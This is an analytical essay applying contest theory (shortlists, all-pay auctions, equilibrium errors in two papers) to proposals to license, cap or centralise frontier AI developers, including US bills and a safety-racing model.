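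Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the ministry will prefer a conservative engine. If both firms develop one, the better engine is likely to win, and with equal costs each firm can expect a profit of 25 percent of the prize. A radical engine has only a 20 percent chance of being the kind the ministry prefers, so neither firm develops one. If one firm's costs are 50 percent higher than the other's, its expected profit from competing directly falls to 16 percent of the prize, and it does better with the radical design. The ministry then gets one engine of each kind, including the kind it prefers. But both firms do less research, because the outcome now depends partly on the ministry's taste.

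If a much weaker firm can be a better second contestant than one as strong as the first, a sponsor who admits only the most efficient firms may get two versions of the same idea. Ganuza and Hauk expect that admitting more firms would also add variety, but they can't show this because their model has only two firms.

The best number of contestants can also change when they are rivals outside the contest. Ozdenoren and Erkurt leave this out by assuming a fixed prize. They note that when AI laboratories tune model architectures or drug companies screen compounds, a firm's earnings depend on how good its own result is, and more than one firm can profit. Such a firm has a reason to do research even if it is unlikely to come first, so an extra rival may discourage it less. Ryvkin and Drugov cite a 2008 paper by Vives as evidence that competition raises investment in innovation, even by the individual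 firm.

Outside markets also affect what firms will pay to enter. In the earlier example based on Fullerton and McAfee's model, the ministry wanted ten engine designs, and its cost after fees was €11 million with two firms and €11.5 million with three. Suppose that taking part teaches each firm something worth €1 million in its civil engine business. Each firm will then pay €1 million more to enter, so the ministry's cost falls to €9 million with two firms and €8.5 million with three, making the larger field cheaper.

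The effect reverses if the firms sell to the same civil customers and the knowledge is valuable only while few of them have it. If it is worth €3 million to each of two firms but nothing once a third has it, the ministry pays €5 million for a contest between two and €11.5 million for one among three. Keeping the third firm out then saves the ministry €6.5 million. Only €0.5 million of that is fixed costs, and the rest comes from selling the two entrants an advantage over their competitors. Civil customers may pay for that advantage through higher prices, which a ministry that looks only at its own budget would not count.

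## Does admitting only the ablest make them work harder?

In Che and Gale's model, firms know each other's costs, so they learn nothing about their rivals from being invited. In many real contests, a firm knows much more about its own ability than its rivals'. If it is shortlisted, it learns that the designer thought its rivals were able too. This might discourage the firm, because its rivals are probably strong, or encourage it, because there are fewer of them.

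Two papers on almost the same contest of this kind reached opposite conclusions. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) originally found that every contestant does the most research when the designer admits everybody. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the ablest contestant does the most research when the designer admits only two. They conflict because the original version of the first paper was wrong about what contestants infer from being on the shortlist. The second paper avoids that mistake but contains another, which undermines its most striking numbers.

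### The contest

Several firms apply, and each knows only its own ability. The designer ranks them correctly by ability and admits only the ablest few. The admitted firms then decide how much research to do, and the one that does the most wins. This is again an all-pay auction. Both papers measure effort by the amount of research, which costs a more able firm less.

The original result of Sun and colleagues held for every distribution of ability, every way of dividing the prize money by rank and every individual contestant. It implied that a designer with room for all the applicants should never turn anyone away. If there wasn't room, their numerical examples suggested either filling the available places or admitting just two contestants.

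Liu and colleagues argue that the right shortlist depends on the designer's goal. A designer who wants the best individual effort should admit two firms and offer one prize. They calculate that, when the number of applicants n is large, this beats an open contest by a factor that grows as log n. A designer who wants the most total effort should admit a fixed share of the applicants and give equal prizes to everyone admitted except the one who finishes last.

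The best share of applicants to admit depends on how ability varies. It is about 15 percent if all abilities from zero up to a maximum are equally likely, and about 10 percent if ability follows an exponential distribution. According to Liu and colleagues, it is never more than about 31.6 percent in a large field, so a designer who knows nothing about the distribution could safely reject 68 percent of the applicants.

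### What a firm learns from getting in

Suppose three engine makers apply for two places, and one has median ability, so each of the other two is equally likely to be stronger or weaker. There are four equally likely cases: both are weaker, only the first is stronger, only the second is stronger, or both are stronger. The median firm gets in unless both are stronger, and in two of the three cases where it gets in, it faces a stronger rival.

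Getting in raises the probability that the firm's remaining rival is stronger from one half to two thirds. But it also makes the firm more likely to win. The firm now knows that it isn't the weakest, so its chance of being the ablest of all rises from one in four to one in three.

The same reasoning works for any abilities. Let a be the firm's own ability, b a rival's, and F(x) the share of applicants with ability below x. Both firms get in if the third is weaker than both, which has probability F(min(a, b)). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, says to multiply the original density f(b) by this probability and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to one:

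new density of b = f(b) × F(min(a, b)) / [F(a) − F(a)²/2].

Liu and colleagues' formula reduces to this when there are three applicants and two places. Sun and colleagues' original formula gives a weaker rival the correct weight, F(b), but gives a stronger rival a weight of 1 instead of F(a).

The original version argued that if a firm has been admitted, any abler firm must have been admitted too. This is true, but the firm's own admission is also evidence about its rivals' abilities. If one rival is stronger, the firm gets in only by beating the other rival, which has probability F(a). The original version left out this factor, so it overstated the probability of stronger rivals.

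For the median firm, the mistaken formula gives an 80 percent chance that the rival is stronger, and so a 20 percent chance that the firm is the ablest. That can't be right, because the firm's chance was 25 percent before it learned it was in the top two, and that news can't make it less likely to be first.

### From beliefs to research

Suppose there is a single prize P. In an open contest with n firms, a firm with ability t is the ablest with probability F(t)ⁿ⁻¹. With a shortlist, this has to be divided by J(t), the firm's chance of getting in. The ablest firm always gets in, so the shortlist removes only cases in which the firm would have lost. A little more research is therefore worth 1/J(t) times as much to an admitted firm as it would be in an open contest. Setting its value equal to its cost at every level of ability gives the research done by a firm with ability x:

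b(x) = P × ∫₀ˣ t × (rate at which F(t)ⁿ⁻¹ rises with t) / J(t) dt.

Both papers contain this formula, but they disagree about J. Suppose a firm's ability is the value of the research, in euros, that it gets from each euro it spends, and is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to one. With three applicants and two places, Liu and colleagues give J(t) as 2t − t². This is the chance that a firm of ability t is admitted, so it is never more than one, and dividing by it increases research. In the original version of their paper, Sun and colleagues give J(t) as 2 − 2t + t², which is never less than one, so dividing by it reduces research.

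The table shows what each version of J implies if the defence ministry offers €20 million.

| Contest | Research by a firm with the highest possible ability (€ million) | Best effort, on average (€ million) | Total effort, on average (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms | 13.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Best two, with the mistaken beliefs | 12.3 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Best two, with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule | 15.5 | 8.5 | 12.4 |

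In this example, admitting only the ablest firms makes them work harder, and total effort rises even though one firm does nothing.

Sun and colleagues revised their paper in February 2025 and reversed its main conclusion. They now find that each admitted contestant does less research as the shortlist gets longer, and that admitting two maximizes the expected best effort. Liu and colleagues posted their paper the same month.

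The revision also clears up an oddity in the original version, which noted that a designer could raise the best effort by splitting a large field at random into two groups and admitting the ablest firm from each. It was hard to see why this would work if admitting the two ablest firms outright did not.

### When the formula is not an equilibrium

The formula for b(x) ensures that a firm can't gain by doing slightly more or slightly less research, but the firm might still gain from a bigger change, such as doing none.

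Suppose a fourth engine maker applies for the same two places. A firm with median ability is admitted half the time and is the ablest one time in eight, so if admitted it has a 25 percent chance of winning, which is worth €5 million. But under the formula it would spend about €6.5 million on research, so it would be better off doing none. With ten applicants, a firm with the highest possible ability would, under the formula, spend €33 million to win €20 million.

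Weak firms learn more about their rivals from getting in than strong firms do. A strong firm expected to get in anyway, but a weak firm can get in only if most of the other applicants are weak too, and in a weak field even a modest amount of research is likely to win. If this effect is large enough, weaker firms have more reason to do research than stronger ones, which contradicts the assumption that the abler firm always does more.

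The revised paper by Sun and colleagues deals with this by defining an "inflated ability" that captures all the effects of the shortlist. Inflated ability must rise with true ability for there to be an equilibrium in which all firms follow the same strategy and abler firms always do more. In a contest with one prize, inflated ability is a firm's ability divided by its chance of being admitted.

This condition is hard to meet. If all abilities from zero to one are equally likely, it holds when the designer turns away one applicant but fails when the designer turns away two or more. A designer who wants to admit two firms out of ten needs a field in which most applicants have very low ability. If F(x) is a power of x, for example, the median applicant can have at most 0.4 percent of the highest possible ability. At that limit, the shortlist raises the average best effort from €3.9 million to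 €5.5 million. The finding that two is the best number is therefore correct where the equilibrium exists, but it applies to far fewer contests than it seems to.

In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues state that the equilibrium always exists. They checked that research is never negative and that it rises with ability, but these checks aren't enough to prove existence. This matters most for their results about large fields, where the further condition needed always fails. With many applicants, the chance of admission jumps from almost zero to almost one over a very small range of ability around the cut-off.

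A simpler argument also rules out the large gains they report. No firm will spend more than the prize, and in a large open contest the best effort is already about half of what the ablest possible firm could achieve by spending the entire prize. A shortlist could therefore at most double the best effort, however many firms apply, so the gain can't keep growing with log n.

Liu and colleagues' claim about total effort is even less accurate. They calculate that the best shortlist raises it by a factor proportional to the number of applicants. But the firms together can't expect to spend more than the total prize money, since any of them could do nothing instead. A large open contest with one prize already turns almost all of that money into research by firms near the top of the ability range, so a shortlist can add almost nothing.

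Suppose 100 engine makers apply and all abilities from zero to one are equally likely. To follow the paper's advice, the ministry would admit 15 firms and divide its €20 million among 14 of them, giving each €1.4 million. According to the paper's formula, each firm would then do roughly €11 million of research. No firm would do that much research for €1.4 million, so the 31.6 percent limit is not a useful guide to how many applicants to admit.

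### Announcing the cut-off

Liu and colleagues have since changed the model so that the designer tells the admitted firms the ability of the best applicant it rejected. In their 2026 paper on contests with an announced cut-off, they write that the earlier models, including their own, "often lack guarantees of equilibrium existence".

This removes the problem, because every admitted firm knows that its rivals are above the cut-off and can infer nothing more about them from its own ability. Weak and strong firms therefore have the same beliefs about their rivals, and the contest works like an ordinary one with fewer and better contestants. There is always an equilibrium in which abler firms do more.

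Two is still the best number for a designer who wants the best individual effort from a large field, but that effort is now only about a third higher than in an open contest. With m firms on the shortlist and a highest possible ability of one, the best effort approaches m/(2m − 1) times the prize, as in the earlier example of equal firms competing for a fixed prize. That is two thirds of the prize with two firms and about half if everyone competes. In a large field, the firms above the cut-off are almost equally able, so it makes sense that they behave like the equal firms in that example.

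The result for small fields is less general. A shortlist of two is best for any number of applicants if all abilities from zero to some maximum are equally likely, but the paper gives an example of another distribution for which a longer one is better.

The finding that the length of the shortlist doesn't affect total effort holds as long as each unit of research costs a firm the same as the last. The admitted firms work harder because they face stronger rivals, which exactly makes up for the research the rejected firms would have done. With three engine makers and two places, total effort averages €10 million, the same as in the open contest, while the average best effort rises from €6.7 million to €7.1 million.

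Announcing the cut-off reduces research in this example. If the ministry had kept it secret, the two firms together would have done €12.4 million of research on average, and the better of them €8.5 million. But secrecy works here only because the ministry turns away a single applicant. With a fourth applicant and the same two places, there would be no equilibrium of this kind, and the ministry couldn't use the formula to predict what the firms would do.

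### Can the designer tell who is ablest?

Both teams assume the designer can rank the applicants correctly before any of them starts work. In their first paper, Liu and colleagues suggest using CVs, competition records or proof of assets. In the second, they cite Kaggle, a data science contest platform where organizers can see the ratings of everyone who registers.

A designer without this kind of information could try to learn the ranking from the firms themselves, for example through Fullerton and McAfee's entry auction. It could also hold a preliminary round and admit the firms that do best. Sun and colleagues studied this option and, in both the original and revised versions of their paper, found no equilibrium in which all firms follow the same strategy and the abler ones always do more in both rounds. A preliminary round might therefore not show which firms are ablest.

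Liu and colleagues simulate a designer who judges applicants by a score that is 60 percent true ability and 40 percent random noise, and who therefore sometimes rejects a very able applicant. With a shortlist of two, the best effort is still higher than in an open contest for all three distributions they try, and close to what a perfect ranking would achieve.

These simulated mistakes are random and affect all applicants alike. But a ministry that relies on track records would tend to overlook new firms, even able ones, in every contest. A regulator choosing among AI developers might do the same.

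A bad enough ranking makes a shortlist worse than no shortlist. Suppose the ministry's ranking of the three engine makers is worthless, so it is effectively picking two of them at random, and the firms know this. The best effort then averages €5 million, which is €1.7 million less than the €6.7 million it averages if all three compete. Using a perfect ranking and announcing the cut-off would gain the ministry only €0.4 million. If the ranking is either perfect or worthless, the ministry should draw up a shortlist only if it is at least 80 percent sure that the ranking is perfect. In a large field, where a good shortlist is worth more, it needs to be 60 percent sure.

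## Proposals to license or limit frontier AI developers

A regulator picking the best few AI developers would need a reliable ranking of them, as the ministry does with its engine makers. The best-known licensing proposals since 2023 avoid this problem by offering a safety licence to every developer that meets a standard. A cap on licences would turn away qualified developers once all the licences were issued. Other proposals would replace competing developers with a single national or international project.

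If six companies met the safety standard, a safety licence would admit all six, while a cap of two would shut out four. Under a single project, all six would have to join it or stop.

### Calls for a safety licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. Neither proposal limited the number of licences.

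Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), discussed licences to release powerful models and licences to develop them. They thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, and they recognized the danger of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, followed with a model bill in 2024, which raised the question of who should hear licence appeals. One commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* wanted regulators to decide on technical grounds, with judges checking only that the process was fair.

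Support for regulation then weakened. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US government became concerned about overregulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. The legal website Just Security points out that a compulsory licence would have needed a basis in statute. But the Foundation for American Innovation argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had in practice created compulsory preapproval. The administration had already revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, over security fears.

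Also in June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company saying such a process should not "become the long-term default". The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress called the framework voluntary in name only in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered.

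This system doesn't limit the number of developers, but it could still discourage new ones. A company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a model can plan for a standard, even a strict one, only if the standard has been published.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

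| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule on release | Every advanced model needs approval | The government can block a dangerous model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

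Hashim and colleagues describe no limit on the number of developers in any of the three proposals, and they consider only MONITOR a full licensing regime. Schiff's press release (Targeted News Service, December 3) presents the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. His earlier essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company.

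The FRONTIER Act places more requirements on larger developers. The July version defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its capabilities and risks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register, follow a published safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also give an independent verifier continuing access to its records.

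Under these rules, a developer can release a model without permission unless the government intervenes. The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. If the developer objects, the Secretary has to justify the order. MONITOR instead requires developers to get approval before they put a model on the market. This difference could matter a great deal to a company with one product and little money.

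Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports, but none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September, by contrast, would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

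The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating competition. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs that developers use. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would start after 18 months, but its emergency powers would start almost at once. When the sponsors released an outline in November, Maloy said developers should "show they've done their homework" before releasing their systems widely. Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

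Any American licence might also face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that restricting the open release of models, or access to them over the internet, would be an administrative prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone can speak or publish. US courts are usually hostile to such rules. A cap might be even harder to defend than a safety licence, because the government would have to explain why it had restricted the speech of a company that met every standard.

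### How the field could shrink without a cap

The fixed cost of taking part limits how many companies can break even, and safety rules add to that cost. In Fullerton and McAfee's lottery-form contest, m equal firms competing for a prize P each earn P/m² before paying a fixed cost g, so at most √(P/g) firms can break even.

Suppose a leading position in AI is worth $20 billion and taking part costs each developer $500 million before it does any research. At most six developers can then break even. All six still could if safety rules added $50 million to each developer's costs, but only four could if the rules added $500 million.

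Audits alone would have to be extremely expensive to have that effect, and the July FRONTIER Act imposes the heaviest duties on the companies that can best afford them. Developers may care more about other drawbacks. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected that auditing and data sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

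Slow approvals could do more to limit the field. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that a requirement for government assessment would have little force until CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If the law also forbade release without approval, a shortage of staff would create a queue. For example, if CAISI had two teams that each took six weeks to assess a model, it could assess about 17 models a year, but five companies that each released four models a year would submit 20. An incumbent could keep selling its approved models while it waited, but a new company might have nothing to sell.

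A compute threshold is less of a barrier, because it determines who has extra duties and doesn't stop anyone from competing. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, which would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, although the July FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise it. A company can avoid the duties by training a slightly smaller model.

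The SAFE AI Act could affect the number of developers in two opposite ways. Its limits on growth might let rivals catch up with the leaders, which would leave more companies at the frontier. But the act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A rich company could survive a damages award that would bankrupt a smaller one, so investors might avoid the smaller one unless it could buy insurance.

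### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models without requiring a licence to develop them or limiting the number of developers. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model has to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

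China requires something closer to a licence. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, calls this a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may output. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China. Many were applications rather than frontier models, but the figure shows that a government can require approval without keeping the field small.

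### Numerical caps and single projects

Governments have capped the number of competitors in other industries. In 1983 the British government decided that, for seven years, it would license only British Telecom and Mercury to run national fixed-line telephone networks. It wanted to give Mercury, the newcomer, time to establish itself. It ended the policy in 1991 and began licensing other companies. A cap on AI developers would work the same way, except that the government would choose among companies that had already entered.

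An outright ban can be seen as a cap of zero, which avoids the question of whom to admit. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers introduced a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

Using contest theory to choose a cap on frontier AI developers means extending work on a different problem. Taylor, Fullerton and McAfee, and Che and Gale advised contest sponsors that wanted a better innovation for their money. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors want to prevent harm to the public, and their stated case for the bill doesn't depend on how many companies compete.

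Other proposals explicitly limit advanced AI development to a single project. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth, writing in the *Financial Times*, suggested an "island", a highly secure facility where governments would let researchers build the most powerful systems while banning private companies from doing so. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023) proposed a multinational consortium that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Its member states would impose a moratorium on development by anyone else.

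OpenAI's leaders suggested a milder version in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grow each year. The second option, which resembles the limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act, would leave the companies separate.

Some supporters of a national project want to win a race rather than slow it down. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. If a government funded such a programme without closing private laboratories, it would add a competitor.

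### The case for fewer developers

Inspecting a few companies is easier than inspecting many. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could run assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors. This argument supports keeping the field from growing very large, but it doesn't show that the government should reduce five companies to two, because inspecting five already looks manageable if CAISI has enough staff.

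Having fewer developers could also make a slowdown easier to arrange. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. A company would find it easier to slow down if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

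In the standard model of a price cartel, an agreement is harder to sustain with more firms. If n equal firms keep to the agreement, each earns 1/n of the industry's profit every year. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit for one year, and then the agreement collapses and profits disappear. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile only if each firm values next year's profit at no less than 1 − 1/n of this year's. That minimum is 50 percent with two firms and 80 percent with five.

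In AI, a company that cheated for a year might gain a lasting lead, so even two developers could find an agreement hard to keep. Some developers have nevertheless offered to slow down without a cap. In September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were promising to go more slowly, and OpenAI temporarily stopped training its strongest models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But OpenAI's pause ended on October 1, so it is weak evidence of whether rivals could keep a long agreement.

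The third advantage is security. A developer's most valuable secret is its model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training, since a thief who copies them can run the model. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would eventually take charge of developing superintelligence, and argued that private start-ups could not protect it from foreign spies.

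If each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 41 percent. With two developers, it is 19 percent. But spies who can no longer attack the other three may concentrate on these two. If that raises each developer's chance to 23 percent, the benefit disappears.

Governments can also improve security directly. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill, included cybersecurity standards for frontier developers. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* would require developers to report critical safety incidents, including unauthorized access to a model's weights. How much security a cap would add depends on how well such rules work and whether the remaining developers would spend more on security than those the cap excluded.

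### The case for more developers

Many opponents of a single AGI project worry most that it would concentrate power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), concluded mainly for this reason that centralizing development would probably be a bad idea. They thought the effect on security was unclear, partly because rival governments would try harder to steal from such an important project. Centralizing would end competition among Western developers but might intensify competition with China.

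In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that other countries would not stand by while the United States tried to gain a permanent advantage, and might sabotage a project of this kind. An international project that included those countries would avoid this objection, but its members would have to agree on who controlled it.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio argued for a network of publicly funded laboratories under shared international rules, rather than one laboratory that would be a single point of failure. The network would keep private companies away from the most dangerous research without putting all of it under one director.

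A licensing agency might misuse its power even if it admitted many companies. The James Madison Institute warns that a president whose officials vet models before release could extract concessions from developers, because a company needs approval before it can earn anything. The institute fears the government might first ask for safety measures and later restrict speech. A cap would increase the government's leverage, because it could threaten to give a company's place to a rival even if it found nothing wrong with the company's models.

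Critics also worry about regulatory capture. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Altman's support for licensing can be interpreted the same way, since OpenAI led the market and would have found a licence easier to get than a newcomer would. But a company can ask for regulation both because it would benefit and because the danger is real, so its self-interest doesn't show that the proposal is wrong.

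Incumbents can also use their influence to weaken rules. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. He thought that business interests had won out over safety. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). If a cap left only two developers, the government would depend more on each, and either could lobby harder by threatening to withdraw from the market.

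Rivals can also check each other's safety claims. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results. Two developers could still do this, though each might go easy on the other to avoid a harsh report in return. A single project would have no comparable rival to test its models, and staff who resigned over safety would have no other frontier developer to join. The government could hire outside testers, but they might know less than a competitor about how such models fail.

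Developers can cooperate on security without merging. A bill from July 2026 would let AI companies share information about threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The bill includes protection against anti-competitive behaviour, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). That protection matters because companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices. An agreement to slow development might also break antitrust law if companies made it without government approval.

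Customers would probably pay more under a cap. Regulators often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Five equal companies score 2,000, and a cap that left two equal companies would raise the score to 5,000. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US agencies presumed a merger illegal if it raised the score by more than 100 and left it above 1,800.

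## What a cap would do to research effort and safety

A government might accept higher prices if a cap made AI development slower or safer. Contest theorists count research as a benefit, so their advice to admit two contestants doesn't establish whether a cap would do either. If two is the best number because each firm then works harder, a regulator who wants slower progress has a reason to license more than two.

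The same contest models can still predict what a cap would do. Suppose five equally able AI developers are competing for a leading position worth $20 billion, and each attempt at a better AI model costs $1 billion. A cap removes three of the developers, and the prize stays the same.

### From five developers to two

In the lottery-form contest of Fullerton and McAfee, five developers make 3.2 attempts each, or 16 in total. With a cap of two, each developer makes five attempts, 56 percent more, but the total falls by 37.5 percent to ten.

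The result is different in Taylor's contest without a deadline, as Ozdenoren and Erkurt solved it. The developers make 20 attempts on average both before and after the cut, so total spending stays at $20 billion, but each remaining developer's spending rises from $4 billion to $10 billion.

In the lottery model, the developers admitted under a cap keep much of the prize money they no longer have to share, and the developers' combined rent rises from $4 billion to $10 billion. In the model without a deadline, they spend all of that money on further attempts.

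They also differ on the frontier, meaning the best model that anyone produces. After Z attempts in the lottery-form contest, the best result is on average better than a share Z/(Z + 1) of everything an attempt could produce. That share falls from 94.1 percent with five developers to 90.9 percent with two. Without a deadline, where each of N developers holds out for a result in the top Nc/W (c being the cost of an attempt and W the prize), the best submission lands on average at

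1 − (Nc/W)/(N + 1),

which rises from 95.8 percent with five developers to 96.7 percent with two. So the same cap holds the frontier back in one model and pushes it forward in the other. These changes look small, but the distance to the best possible result grows by 55 percent in the lottery and shrinks by 20 percent without a deadline.

The table adds two contests from earlier sections: Taylor's tournament with time for only two attempts per contestant, and the all-pay auction with a fixed prize. Each cell gives the figure for five developers, then for two.

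| What a regulator might want | Lottery-form contest | Search without a deadline | Two attempts each | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less total spending ($ billion) | 16 to 10 | 20 to 20 | 9.2 to 3.5 | 20 to 20 |
| Less spending by the losers ($ billion) | 12.8 to 5.0 | 16 to 10 | 7.6 to 1.9 | 8.9 to 6.7 |
| Less effort by each developer ($ billion) | 3.2 to 5.0 | 4 to 10 | 1.84 to 1.76 | 4 to 10 |
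| A slower frontier (best output) | 94.1% to 90.9% | 95.8% to 96.7% | 91% to 80% | Highest effort rises from $11.1 billion to $13.3 billion |

A cap reduces the losers' spending in all four contests, so contest theory supports a cap if the regulator's main complaint is duplicated research. A cap slows the frontier in the first and third contests but speeds it up in the other two. A sponsor buying the best output would rank the results in the last row in the opposite order from a regulator who wants a slower frontier.

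If developers try different approaches, as in Terwiesch and Xu's model of ideation projects, the cut lowers the best output whenever the prize was large enough for all five to break even. The value lost also depends on how much better exceptional models are than good ones, which a percentile doesn't measure.

It's unclear which column best describes AI. A developer can keep training new models indefinitely, which fits the model without a deadline. But if a large training run takes months and a lead doesn't last much longer than that, a developer may get only one or two attempts before a rival's release changes what it has to beat. Then the third column fits better, and a cap would slow progress at the frontier considerably.

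### Teams that trade safety for speed

None of these contests can end in disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds that possibility in a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

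A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e measures enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings in se/μ. Its cost is the extra danger if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Setting the two equal gives

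s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if that number is above one. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about its own AI being dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability or everyone's. The table applies their formulas with enmity set to one half. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team in the race as much as the difference in capability between the weakest and most capable possible teams. When μ is 5, it helps as much as a fifth of that difference.

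| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Two teams are usually safer than five. Five can be safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. With this level of enmity, five teams are safer only once μ exceeds about 3.8, when the risk is already down to about 5 percent with either number.

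In the last row, where everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. If that lead is Δ, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, because at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. So if a regulator licenses only the ablest two of five teams, the shortlist Fullerton and McAfee recommend for efficiency, the lead is unchanged and the risk stays at 67 percent. The risk falls to 42 percent only if the regulator picks the two without regard to ability.

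Armstrong and colleagues prefer to encourage teams to merge. A merger between the top two teams would help even in the public case, because the merged team's nearest rival would be the team that had been third.

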